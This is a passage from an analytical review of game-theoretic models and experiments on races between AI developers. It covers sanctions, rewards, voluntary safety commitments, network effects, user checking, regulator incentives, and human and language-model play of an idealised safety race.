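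*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists as one limitation its model's assumption that a state either wins the race or does not. It also questions the assumption that defeat by a rival state is no better than destruction by an AI. States would probably prefer to be conquered by humans, which could make breaking an agreement somewhat more tempting when the chance of disaster is low.

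A small change to the short race shows how much depends on the loser getting nothing. Suppose a slower team still receives a share λ of the prize, and the winner gets the rest. The preferred line stays the same, because two teams of the same kind still split the prize equally. Safety has the larger row total when

1/2 + λ > m × (1 − λ) + m/2

At a speed of 1.5, the selection line falls from 0.78 to 0.71 if the loser gets a tenth of the prize, to 0.60 if it gets a quarter, and to 0.33 if it gets half. At 0.33, the selection line meets the preferred line and the dilemma zone closes.

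*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that has a comparable feature. In that model, the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety, and a disaster destroys the technology's value for everybody. Otherwise, each loser gets a fraction 1 − e of what the winner gets. When e is zero, all teams benefit equally whoever wins, so none has a reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

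Gan estimated how much of the pressure to race comes from the contest for the prize. In an illustrative scenario with three companies, racing takes them through the last stage of AI development in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a common rule on research effort would extend that stage to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Removing the contest alone closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between the two probabilities. This figure overstates the contest's share, because the result depends on whether one removes the contest before or after making each company bear the full danger it creates. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent in a scenario where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, both causes would disappear if every company published its findings immediately, since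 no company could then get ahead. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The short race also assumes that the prize disappears when the winner suffers a disaster. If the prize instead passes to a surviving rival, and disasters strike teams independently, a safe team wins it from an unsafe one with probability p_r, and two unsafe teams lose it only if both suffer disasters. At a speed of 1.5, the preferred line then rises to 0.58 and the selection line falls to 0.59, so the dilemma zone almost vanishes. Above 0.67, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does, and an industry can no longer get stuck in unsafe habits. This version suits a failure that bankrupts one company and leaves its customers looking for another supplier, but not a catastrophe that also destroys the market.

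## Sanctions, rewards, commitments and networks as ways to make safety spread

Teams in a race can change its payoffs themselves. A careful team can report a careless rival to the authorities, refuse to work with it, or share staff and knowledge with other careful teams. Han and colleagues added such responses to their race model in 2020. Sanctions and rewards in the model change a team's speed, because speed determines who wins the prize.

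### Slowing a rival down

A sanctioning team, PS, always works safely. When its rival has worked unsafely in one round, PS slows the rival in the next, which also slows PS itself. Suppose both lose the same amount of speed, δ. The unsafe team completes s steps in the first round and s − δ in each later one, so it finishes after

1 + (W − s)/(s − δ) = (W − δ)/(s − δ)

rounds. When W is large this is close to W/(s − δ). The unsafe team still wins, but its average payoff per round falls. In units of B/W, and ignoring the small income from products, the payoffs are:

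| | Meets PS | Meets AU |
|---|---|---|
| **PS** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **AU** | (1 − p_r)(s − δ) | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

PS has the larger row total when 1/2 exceeds (1 − p_r)(3s − 2δ)/2, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2δ)

(The formula printed in the paper multiplies W by the number of rounds where the derivation divides by it.) At a speed of 1.5, the selection line falls as the sanction grows:

| Slowdown δ | PS selected over AU above |
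|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |

With no slowdown, this is the original selection line. When δ reaches s, the unsafe team can no longer finish, and the selection line meets the preferred line at 1 − 1/s. This closes the dilemma zone if we consider only this pair of strategies.

Han and colleagues note that punishment in ordinary social dilemmas works only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher. In the race, even a sanction that slows the punisher as much as the target helps, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so slowing down further does it little harm.

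The result depends on averaging payoffs over rounds. An equal slowdown delays the unsafe team's victory but doesn't prevent it. If teams compared winnings per race, the selection line would stay at 0.67 until δ reached s, where the sanction stops the unsafe team completely. In a single race for lasting supremacy, mild sanctions of this kind are therefore much weaker than the table suggests.

### Careful teams that leave the sanctions to others

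The line is drawn from PS and AU alone, but the population also contains AS teams, which never sanction anyone. When everyone is safe, PS and AS earn the same, so AS can replace PS by chance. AU then spreads among the AS teams. After that, PS can displace AU, and the cycle starts again.

This cycle can undo most of the benefit. The payoff formulas of Han and colleagues give the long-run results below for 100 teams, with β = 0.01, s = 1.5 and the usual prize and income. The average payoff is per team per round.

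| Disaster probability | Sanction | Time spent unsafe | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 100% | 69 |
| 0.1 | Both teams lose 1 | 100% | 69 |
| 0.1 | PS loses 0.3, rival loses 1 | 12% | 53 |
| 0.7 | None | 99.99% | 23 |
| 0.7 | Both teams lose 1 | 95% | 24 |
| 0.7 | PS loses 0.3, rival loses 1 | 1% | 51 |

At a disaster probability of 0.7, a sanction that costs both teams 1 makes PS about 150 times as likely to take over from AU as the reverse, but the population is still unsafe 95 per cent of the time. PS needs thousands of attempts to displace AU, whereas AS needs only about a hundred to drift in among PS teams, and AU about a hundred to drift in among AS teams. The pairwise test therefore predicts the result poorly, as it does in other games with three strategies.

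The sanction that slows PS less works much better because it changes who wins. PS continues at a speed of 0.7 while its rival drops to 0.5, so PS overtakes it and takes the whole prize. PS then has the larger row total when 1/2 + 0.7 exceeds m/2, which is true at a speed of 1.5 even with no risk of disaster.

At low risk, in the innovation zone, strong sanctions that burden the sanctioner little suppress unsafe work even though the teams would earn more from it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. At a disaster probability of 0.1, it lowers each team's earnings in the table by about 16 per round. This figure excludes harm to outsiders. If one team's disaster harmed outsiders by more than 3.5 times what a safe team earns, safety would be the better outcome at that risk too.

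The paper reports how often teams are unsafe, but not their payoffs after subtracting what they spend on sanctions. The payoffs in the table approximate welfare only because mutations are so rare that everyone nearly always uses the same strategy. A population made up entirely of PS teams has nobody to punish, so it spends nothing on sanctions. An industry in which careful and careless firms compete for years would spend much more.

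### Speeding up a careful partner

A rewarding team, RS, works safely and speeds up any partner that does the same. This raises the partner's speed by a gain and lowers its own by a cost. Two rewarders therefore both move at a speed of 1 + gain − cost. Against an unsafe team they have nobody to reward, and they lose just as AS does. RS has the larger row total against AU when

p_r > 1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3s)

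Rewards lower the original line only if the gain is greater than the cost. In one example from Han and colleagues, the gain is 3 and the cost is 1.5. At a speed of 1.5, the line falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

That example assumes a large gain in speed. Two rewarders move at 2.5, faster than two unsafe teams, so they lose no time by being careful. Even a net gain of 0.5 would let them match unsafe teams. The model assumes that sharing staff and knowledge can produce such a gain, but whether it can depends on the industry.

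Rewarders (RS) also lose to the AS teams they help, which accept the extra speed, give none back, and win the whole prize. In the part of the dilemma zone where RS can displace AU, the population therefore cycles from AS to AU to RS and back to AS. Rewarders are always rare, but they let the population move from unsafe work to safety.

For the same reason, rewards do little harm in the innovation zone. AS teams quickly replace rewarders, and AU teams quickly replace AS. A population of sanctioning teams (PS) lasts longer, because AS has no advantage over PS and can replace it only by chance.

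In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues found sanctions at least as effective as rewards, except when rewards were costly but brought much larger gains. When they allowed all four strategies, the results were close to those with sanctions alone. A sanctioning team (PS) accepts help from a rewarding team (RS) without returning it, so PS displaces RS as easily as AS does.

They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and that strong sanctions suit technologies known to be high-risk, such as new aircraft and medical products. This advice follows if the main aim under uncertainty is to avoid over-regulation. A regulator who worries more about harm to the public could reasonably prefer sanctions in both cases.

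### Agreements that teams may decline

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tried to get the benefits of sanctions without knowing the risk in advance. In their model, two teams can agree before a race to work safely in every round. The agreement stands only if both accept it. A team that declines may work unsafely without punishment, but a team that accepts and then works unsafely is sanctioned.

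The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Accepts an agreement? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| PS | Yes | Safe under an agreement, unsafe otherwise; punishes a partner that breaks it |
| AS-in | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafe, so it breaks every agreement |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafe |

The agreement works because a careful team no longer has to be careful alone. When PS meets AU-out, there is no agreement, so both work unsafely and finish together. In units of B/W, before any cost of making agreements, the payoffs are:

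| | Meets PS | Meets AU-out |
|---|---|---|
| **PS** | 1/2 | m/2 |
| **AU-out** | m/2 | m/2 |

PS has the larger row total when m is below 1, which is also the condition for safety to be the preferred collective outcome. There is also no tipping share to overcome, because when m is below 1, PS earns more than AU-out against a PS team and the same against an AU-out team. A lone PS team therefore loses nothing, unlike a lone safe team in the original race.

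This comparison also shows that agreements spread over AU-out only where they leave the teams better off. Suppose each team that enters an agreement pays a tenth of the whole prize for it. Two PS teams then get 0.4 each, and PS has the larger total when m is below 0.8. Two PS teams earn more than two unsafe ones under the same condition.

The cheats are harder to deal with. AU-in accepts an agreement, which gets PS to work safely, and then races ahead. If the sanction slows both teams equally, AU-in earns what AU earned against PS before, so PS has the larger row total only when the disaster probability is above 1 − 1/(3s − 2δ). At a speed s of 1.5 and a δ of 1, cheats can displace PS at disaster probabilities between 0.33 and 0.60. AS-in makes this worse because it benefits when other teams punish cheats, without punishing any itself.

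Han and colleagues calculate that, with 100 teams and β = 1, AU-out dominates when the risk is low, PS when it is intermediate and AS-out when it is high. Cheats appear when sanctions are inefficient. At a disaster probability of 0.6, the option to make agreements reduces unsafe work for most combinations of sanction cost and effect. At 0.75 and 0.9, safety dominates with or without that option. In the innovation zone, agreements prevent the over-regulation that strong, low-cost sanctions would otherwise cause, because AU-out teams are never exposed to punishment.

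An outside institution can punish the cheats instead. To make a cheat slower than its victim, the institution must slow it by more than s − 1. Han and colleagues found much the same pattern with institutional punishment, though smaller sanctions had weaker results in the dilemma zone. They leave the institution's costs to future work, so their results do not show whether it would be worth paying for.

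The freedom to decline an agreement is a strength only if the teams' interests are the ones that matter. Two teams with a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a speed of 1.5 both prefer to stay out of an agreement, however much a disaster would harm other people. A regulator who wants to protect the public would have to make some agreements compulsory or make declining them less attractive.

Firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a contract. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which involves no promises or punishments, a leading firm can pause once it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, and resume when safety research or its rival catches up. The rival keeps racing until it catches up with the leader.

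### Races in which some teams have many rivals

So far every team has been equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places the teams on a network instead. Each team races each of its neighbours, adds up the payoffs, and sometimes copies a randomly chosen neighbour under the Fermi rule with β = 1. Selection is too strong for the structure coefficient to apply, so Cimpeanu and co-authors simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 teams.

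On a square grid, the results are nearly the same as in a fully mixed population, whether each team has four neighbours or eight. The three zones therefore remain when teams compete locally, as long as every team has the same number of rivals.

The results change on scale-free networks, in which most teams have a few links and a few hubs have very many. In a short race, safety spreads over a much wider range of disaster probabilities, although part of the dilemma zone remains. The effect is stronger when a team's neighbours are often linked to one another. In long races, these networks produce more risk-taking where the teams gain from it, but also some where safety would be better for them.

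Hubs explain why safety gains in short races. A hub earns a lot because it runs many races, so its neighbours tend to copy it. An unsafe hub at first wins a whole prize from each safe neighbour, worth m after allowing for disaster, but being copied reduces this to m/2. A safe hub benefits from being copied, and then earns 1/2 from each neighbour, which is more than m/2 throughout the dilemma zone.

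These results depend on adding up each team's payoffs across races. When Cimpeanu and co-authors divided each team's payoff by its number of links, the results were almost the same as on the even networks. The effect may occur among real firms if they imitate the largest company, but it should largely disappear if they compare profit per product or return on investment, as managers and investors often do.

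Some simulations also included teams that are always safe and never copy anyone. In a short race, placing these teams at the network's hubs reduced unsafe work sharply when the probability of disaster was 0.5, and more gradually when it was 0.1, which is in the innovation zone. In a long race, placing just one such team at the largest hub made the whole population safe in most runs, including where the teams would have earned more by taking risks.

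A regulator might therefore do well to start with the best-connected firms, much as Heal and Kunreuther recommend starting with the most dangerous ones. But the paper measures only the frequency of unsafe work and doesn't subtract the cost of getting a hub to stay safe. That cost could be high, because a hub gives up the most by not exploiting its neighbours.

### Customers who check

Users can punish an unsafe developer by leaving. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model AI users and developers as two populations, where members of each copy the most successful members of their own population. A user and a developer interact for r rounds. The developer offers either a safe or an unsafe system. Offering an unsafe system saves the cost of safety but brings a penalty if the user adopts it.

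Some users always adopt and others never do. A third group adopts at first, checks the system in every round at a cost, and stops using it if it proves unsafe. The last two groups eventually check less often, one after several safe rounds in a row and the other after several unsafe ones, when it gives up on the developer. Bashir and colleagues define trust as this reduced checking, not as adoption.

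Developers never meet one another here, so there is no row total to calculate. For each kind of user, the pairwise test simply asks which type of developer earns more:

| Users | Unsafe development pays better when |
|---|---|
| Always adopt | cost of safety > penalty |
| Never adopt | always, since safety costs money and earns nothing |
| Check every round | (income − penalty)/r > income − cost of safety |

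The left side of the last condition is small because a checking user leaves after one round. In the main example, a developer earns 4 a round from each user, safety costs 0.5 and there are ten rounds. A safe developer averages 3.5 a round and an unsafe one at most 0.4, even with no penalty, so checking by users can be enough to discipline developers.

Once checking has made all developers safe, users who never check get the same benefit as those who do, without the cost of checking, so others copy them. When nobody checks, only a penalty above the cost of safety keeps developers from turning unsafe. In the race, AS teams have the same effect as users who never check when they replace the teams that punish.

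Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run regimes:

| Users | Developers | Stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | Unsafe | Unsafe systems harm users |
| Always adopt | Unsafe | Unsafe systems still benefit users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Always adopt | Safe | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

If unsafe systems harm users, a high penalty makes the good regime, with safe developers and users who adopt, stable. It doesn't remove the bad regime, with unsafe developers and no adoption, because developers face no penalty when nobody uses their product. The outcome then depends on the starting point, as in a coordination game. Suppose the penalty is 1, safety costs 0.5, and an unsafe system does a user a fifth as much harm as a safe one does good. Leaving aside users who check, adopting is better for users once more than a sixth of developers are safe,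 and being safe is better for developers once more than half of users adopt.

Low checking costs help a population reach the good regime. Bashir and colleagues simulated a penalty of only 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety. Developers became safe when checking costs were low, alternated between safe and unsafe when checking cost 0.5 a round, and turned unsafe when it cost 1, after which users stopped adopting. When individuals learned from their own experience instead of copying others, safety survived higher checking costs, especially if people experimented often, because some users always kept checking.

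They conclude that penalties must exceed the cost of safety and that checking must remain affordable. This is sound advice, though their results show that each can partly replace the other. A large enough penalty keeps an established safe market stable without checking, and cheap checking can keep developers behaving safely for a long time under a weak penalty. A policymaker needs both mainly because checking tends to fade and a penalty alone may not establish a safe market.

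Bashir and colleagues warn that their conditions compare strategies only two at a time, and that chance can displace a strategy that wins its pairwise comparisons. They therefore check the conditions against simulations that include every strategy. They measure adoption and safe development, and do not subtract the cost of enforcing the penalty from the benefits.

### Who makes the regulator work?

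In that model the penalty is fixed, but real regulators can also neglect their work, so other models make enforcement a choice. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators decide whether to enforce the rules, developers whether to comply, and users whether to trust the product. Some users trust it only if the regulator has a good reputation. According to *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), earlier work on this game found that effective regulation and safe development need such users, since unconditional trust gives regulators no reason to make an effort. The same paper adds a fourth population, media commentators, who can investigate both regulators and developers.

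*Both eyes open* (2023) studies a market of private regulators that governments pay to watch AI companies. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe system they catch destabilises this market, because they would lose their income when companies behaved well. Regulators stay vigilant if the government pays them unless they miss unsafe behaviour. Unless unsafe systems would greatly harm outsiders, the paper advises against making these payments too generous, because that risks over-regulation.

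Weak incentives can fail whatever mix of strategies a population starts with. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models governments, AI companies and users, and runs the replicator equation from 64 starting mixtures. With small rewards and fines, all 64 led to the same non-cooperative outcome. A suitable balance of the two led to regulation, truthful output and adoption by users. An initial campaign could not have made up for the small incentives in this model, but in the model of Bashir and colleagues a campaign can be what is needed.

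These models leave out the race between developers, which is modelled separately, without users. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the connection between the two kinds of model as an open problem, including when users' decisions to trust and adopt AI would slow a risky race and when they would speed it up.

### More cooperation, less welfare

An intervention can change behaviour as intended and still leave the population worse off. In *Cooperation versus social welfare*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) review the hidden costs of methods for promoting cooperation and argue that designers should aim for the highest total payoff of the population rather than the most cooperation.

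A simple game shows how the two goals can conflict. Each player can give up 1 so that another player gains 2. Each earns 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if nobody does. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) let an institution pay for rewards or punishments in such games, and subtract its spending from the players' payoffs.

In a large population, cooperation spreads only if the reward is worth slightly more than 1 to each cooperator. If half of every payment is lost to administration, the institution has to spend 2 per cooperator. When everyone cooperates, each player has 2, including the reward, but the institution's spending cancels this out. Welfare is then zero, the same as if nobody had cooperated. If more than half is lost, full cooperation leaves society worse off than none.

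Punishment has the opposite pattern of costs. Suppose the institution spends 1 for every 1 it takes from a defector. A fine slightly above 1 makes everyone cooperate, so there is nobody left to punish and welfare is 1 per player. With a fine of 0.9, everyone keeps defecting and loses 0.9, the institution spends another 0.9 on each of them, and welfare is −1.8 per player. A slightly too weak punishment is therefore far worse than none, while a slightly too weak reward wastes little because few players take it.

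Nguyen and colleagues prove that the welfare-maximising reward is either zero or close to a simple target value, and that it can differ from the reward that secures a given level of cooperation at the lowest cost. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) had already reported a large gap between these two rewards and simulated rewards on square grids.

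Their measure of welfare makes these results hard to apply to long-run policy. It adds up payoffs over every step of a takeover, from the first newcomer until one strategy has replaced the other, but leaves out the uniform population that follows, so slower takeovers count for more. With 100 players and no administrative losses, the total is about 1.7 times as high when the reward exactly cancels the disadvantage of cooperating as when the reward is overwhelming. Neither strategy has an advantage in the first case, so the takeover lasts longer. A government that cares about how people behave after a takeover would not want to prolong it.

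*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) adds an institution to a prisoner's dilemma in which players can reward or punish one another. Peer punishment increases cooperation the most, but peer rewards lead to higher welfare after subtracting the institution's costs. Paying the players who reward or punish others substantially improves both cooperation and welfare, while subsidising those who only cooperate has little effect. If this carries over to technology races, a regulator with a small budget should support the firms that report careless rivals, since other careful firms would otherwise leave the reporting to them.

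## Experiments with people and language models

Economists have tested equilibrium selection on people for decades, mostly by paying students to play coordination games. In stag hunts, risk dominance predicts fairly well which equilibrium an experienced group reaches, though the setting also matters. Risk dominance was a much worse predictor in a 2026 experiment in which people played a version of the technology race.

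### Stag hunts for money

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants, then ran a new one. In the main version, 70 students faced 16 stag hunts on one screen in each of 15 periods, with a new partner every period. The screen called the choices only "1" and "2". Hunting stag together always paid 90 and hunting hare together 60, but the other two payoffs varied, so that stag was risk-dominant in half of the games. Eight of the 16 games show the pattern:

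| Hare against stag pays | Stag against hare pays | Stag's basin of attraction | Chose stag in period 1 | Chose stag in period 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 9% | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 38% | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 30 | 45% | 56% | 36% |
| 45 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 40% |
| 25 | 10 | 57% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 76% | 84% | 97% |

In the last period, most participants chose stag in seven of the eight games where it was risk-dominant, and in none of the eight where it was not. Choices varied less between games in the first period, when the share choosing stag ranged from 39 to 84 per cent across all 16 games. In the last period, it ranged from 9 to 97 per cent.

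Stag should become more common if its first-period share is above the tipping share, which is one minus the basin, and less common otherwise. This prediction held in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, stag started above its tipping share but declined. Averages hide differences between sessions, each of which was a separate population of 16 to 22 people. In the game with a basin of 57 per cent, stag rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another.

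Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that stag's risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose stag, although the share who do rises with the size of stag's basin. In the earlier experiments, some sessions reached 100 per cent stag when hare was risk-dominant. Stag also reached high levels when they ran the game with a basin of 38 per cent on its own, rather than among 15 others. In the first period of the 16-game version, people chose stag more often when it had larger basins in the neighbouring games on the screen.

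The researchers tested whether cautious people avoid stag because its payoff varies more. In one version of the experiment, points raised a participant's chance of winning $35 instead of converting into dollars, which should make the participant's attitude to risk irrelevant. By the last period, choices did not differ significantly from those in the main version, which is evidence against this explanation.

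### Equal tipping shares, different choices

Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games that all have a tipping share of 80 per cent. Stag pays 45 against stag and 0 against hare in each, and only hare's payoffs differ:

| | Hare against stag | Hare against hare | Chose stag in period 1 | In period 8 |
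|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 35 | 40 | 53% | 31% |
| Second game | 40 | 20 | 70% | 55% |
| Third game | 42 | 12 | 75% | 71% |

Eight groups of eight people played each game 75 times. (The percentages come from the pooled data of Dal Bó and colleagues, and those for the third game include a later experiment that used it again.)

The better strategy's payoff advantage, which Battalio and colleagues call the optimisation premium, is twice as large in the first game as in the second at any mixture of strategies. In the third game it is 0.6 times as large as in the second. Under the Fermi rule, doubling every payoff difference is the same as doubling the selection strength β, so an imitation model would predict a faster decline of stag in the first game.

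But hare is also safer in the first game, where its two payoffs are only 5 apart, compared with 30 in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separated the two effects, again using games with a tipping share of 80 per cent. A larger premium had no effect on how often people chose stag when the relative spread of the two strategies' payoffs stayed the same. When hare's payoffs became relatively less spread out but the premium stayed the same, people chose hare much more often.

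This result is hard to reconcile with the imitation models. Two games with the same premium and tipping share have identical payoff differences at every mixture, so the Fermi rule predicts identical behaviour. People evidently also care how much a strategy's payoff can vary. This suggests that, in choices about safety precautions, a careful firm's fear of losing everything to a careless rival may matter more than the row totals imply.

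### Groups that depend on their least careful member

Group size has a stronger effect than any of these payoff changes. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments with a minimum-effort game, in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7. Everyone gains from a higher group minimum, but a higher number costs the player who picks it. The game resembles a precaution that fails if any one member neglects it.

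Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower. Each player then earns 90 cents if all choose 7 and 30 cents if all choose 1. Somebody who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 loses 30 cents. Weber also collected results from several experiments, including those of van Huyck and colleagues:

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 in the fifth period | Minimum of 1 in the fifth period |
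|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The group version of the sum inequality predicts the right direction. If N players can choose only 7 or 1, a player who chooses 7 gets 90 cents if all the others do too and loses 30 cents in each of the other N − 1 cases, while a player who chooses 1 always gets 30 cents. Added up over the N cases, the two choices have equal totals for two players, and choosing 1 has the larger total in any bigger group. In a group of 15, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all 14 others do so is above one half. If they choose independently, each must be more than 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

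Pairs did better than we would expect from this tie, probably because the same two people kept meeting. A player could choose 7, accept a small loss and wait for the partner to follow. Players couldn't do this in the stag hunt experiments of Dal Bó and colleagues, because partners changed every period.

Weber got some large groups to cooperate by starting them with two people and gradually adding members until they reached 12. Groups that started with 12 members never sustained a minimum above 1. Several of the groups that grew kept a higher minimum, and some kept it at 7, but only when newcomers had seen the group's earlier results. A safety agreement that begins with two firms and admits others that can inspect its record might benefit in the same way, provided the firms are in a coordination game.

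### People in a technology race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which reports an online version of the race. Each participant ran a company that competed against one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The income per round was the same as in the race model's main example, so unsafe development was the better choice in any single round.

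The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, while a player who finished behind faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe.

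After each round, participants saw both players' choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished: 97 in the 10 per cent group, 104 in the 60 per cent group and 139 in the 90 per cent group. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

### Three groups in three zones

With these payoffs, mutual safety is the better outcome for the players when the maximum risk is above 13 per cent, and safety is risk-dominant when it is above 66 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate the first of these lines but not the second. The three groups fall in three different zones:

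| Maximum risk | Zone | Kind of game | Tipping share of safe players | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | Deadlock | None | 64.0% |
| 60% | Dilemma | Coordination game | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Compliance | Coordination game | 3% | 56.4% |

(The zones, games and tipping shares are calculated here for always-safe (AS) and always-unsafe (AU) players alone. The observed rates cover the second round onwards.)

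The two groups behaved almost identically, although the long-run prediction was that nearly everyone would be unsafe at 60 per cent risk and safe at 90 per cent. More than half of the choices at the highest risk were unsafe, even though two players who are always unsafe expect only 6.8 each at that level. In the climate-target experiment, by contrast, far more groups succeeded when the risk was high.

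Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypothesis that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60. They also expected choices to depend on attitudes to risk, which they measured by asking each participant to pick one of six coin-flip gambles. The data supported neither hypothesis.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that early behaviour did not match their model. Its higher rate of unsafe play is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for participants' backgrounds and the influence of paired players on each other. The groups also differed in composition, with South Africans making up about 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the level of risk affected behaviour.

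The race experiment is also a limited test of the evolutionary prediction. Each person raced once, against one opponent, and never saw which strategies had earned the most in other races, so participants had little chance to copy successful ones. In the stag hunts, participants also responded less to payoffs at first than they did after 15 periods. Repeating the race with new opponents, and showing participants which strategies had earned the most, would test the prediction more directly.

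### Following a rival and falling behind

After the registered hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. The clearest was that people tended to make unsafe choices after their opponent had made one. In one regression, an unsafe move by the opponent more than doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round.

The strength of this effect depends on the analysis. The registered regression allows for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play throughout. In that analysis, an opponent's unsafe move raises the odds of unsafe play by only about a third after a player's own safe move, and the result falls just short of the usual standard of significance. Part of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

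The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, those further behind were more likely to become unsafe, but this result is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for first-round choices. By contrast, players who had just made an unsafe move were more likely to make another if they were ahead. In a simpler regression that does not separate these cases, players who were ahead played unsafely slightly more often.

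The setback rule gives a trailing player a good reason to be unsafe, even without a fear of falling behind. Unsafe development earns 1.4 more in every round, whatever the rival does, and the player risks a setback only by catching up. Someone who expects to lose therefore gives up nothing by being unsafe. Fear of falling behind may add to this incentive, but the experiment cannot separate the two. A version in which losers could also suffer a setback would help to separate them.

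### A model with four strategies

Many participants began with an unsafe move and then responded to their opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a strategy called CAS ("conditionally antisocial safe") to AS, AU and CS (conditionally safe). Like CS, CAS copies the opponent's last move, but its first move is unsafe.

CAS outcompetes AS by gaining half a step in the first round, then working safely and winning. One unsafe round out of nine adds little risk, so even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a CAS player earns about 97 on average against an AS player, compared with 59 for another AS player.

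With strong selection (β = 2), the model predicts that AU prevails when the maximum risk is below about 20 per cent, CAS from there to about 60 per cent, and CS above that. Two CAS players provoke each other into being unsafe throughout, while two CS players are always safe. The predicted rate of unsafe play therefore drops steeply at a maximum risk of about 60 per cent, close to the 66 per cent threshold from the two-strategy test. A small error in the assumed payoffs could explain a wrong prediction for the 60 per cent group, which was near that drop, but not for the 90 per cent group.

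CS also benefits somewhat from the setback rule, which exempts losers. It always finishes just behind AU, so it earns 16.6 with no risk of a setback. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that is more than AU's expected payoff of 6.8 against another AU player. If losers were also exposed to setbacks, CS would lose much of this advantage.

The model matches the behaviour of real people only with much weaker selection (β = 0.01) and random experimentation in 5 per cent of updates. At this β, a player who sees somebody earning 50 more, half the value of the prize, copies that person with a probability of only 62 per cent. Weak selection is not enough by itself. In a population of 100 with only AS and AU, the fixation formula with the same β and very rare experimentation still predicts unsafe play more than 99 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and almost no unsafe play at 90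 per cent. Frequent experimentation makes the shift from unsafe to safe play more gradual because it keeps bringing back strategies that do badly.

Fernández Domingos and Han say that the fitted model reproduces the general pattern across the three groups. This is modest support, because there are only three groups to match and the observed rates are close to the 50% unsafe choices expected if a population picked among the four strategies at random. The fit also removes most of the zones' practical value. Payoffs still make some strategies more common than others, but crossing a boundary no longer switches a population from nearly all unsafe to nearly all safe. A regulator could not assume that an industry just inside the compliance zone would be mostly safe without intervention.

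### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published a study in which language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, played this game against copies of themselves. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared them with the human data and with the four-strategy model under strong selection. The four-strategy model predicts 99.2 per cent unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 98.0 per cent at 60 and 1.9 per cent at 90. The observed rates for people and five of the language models, rounded to whole numbers, were:

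| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
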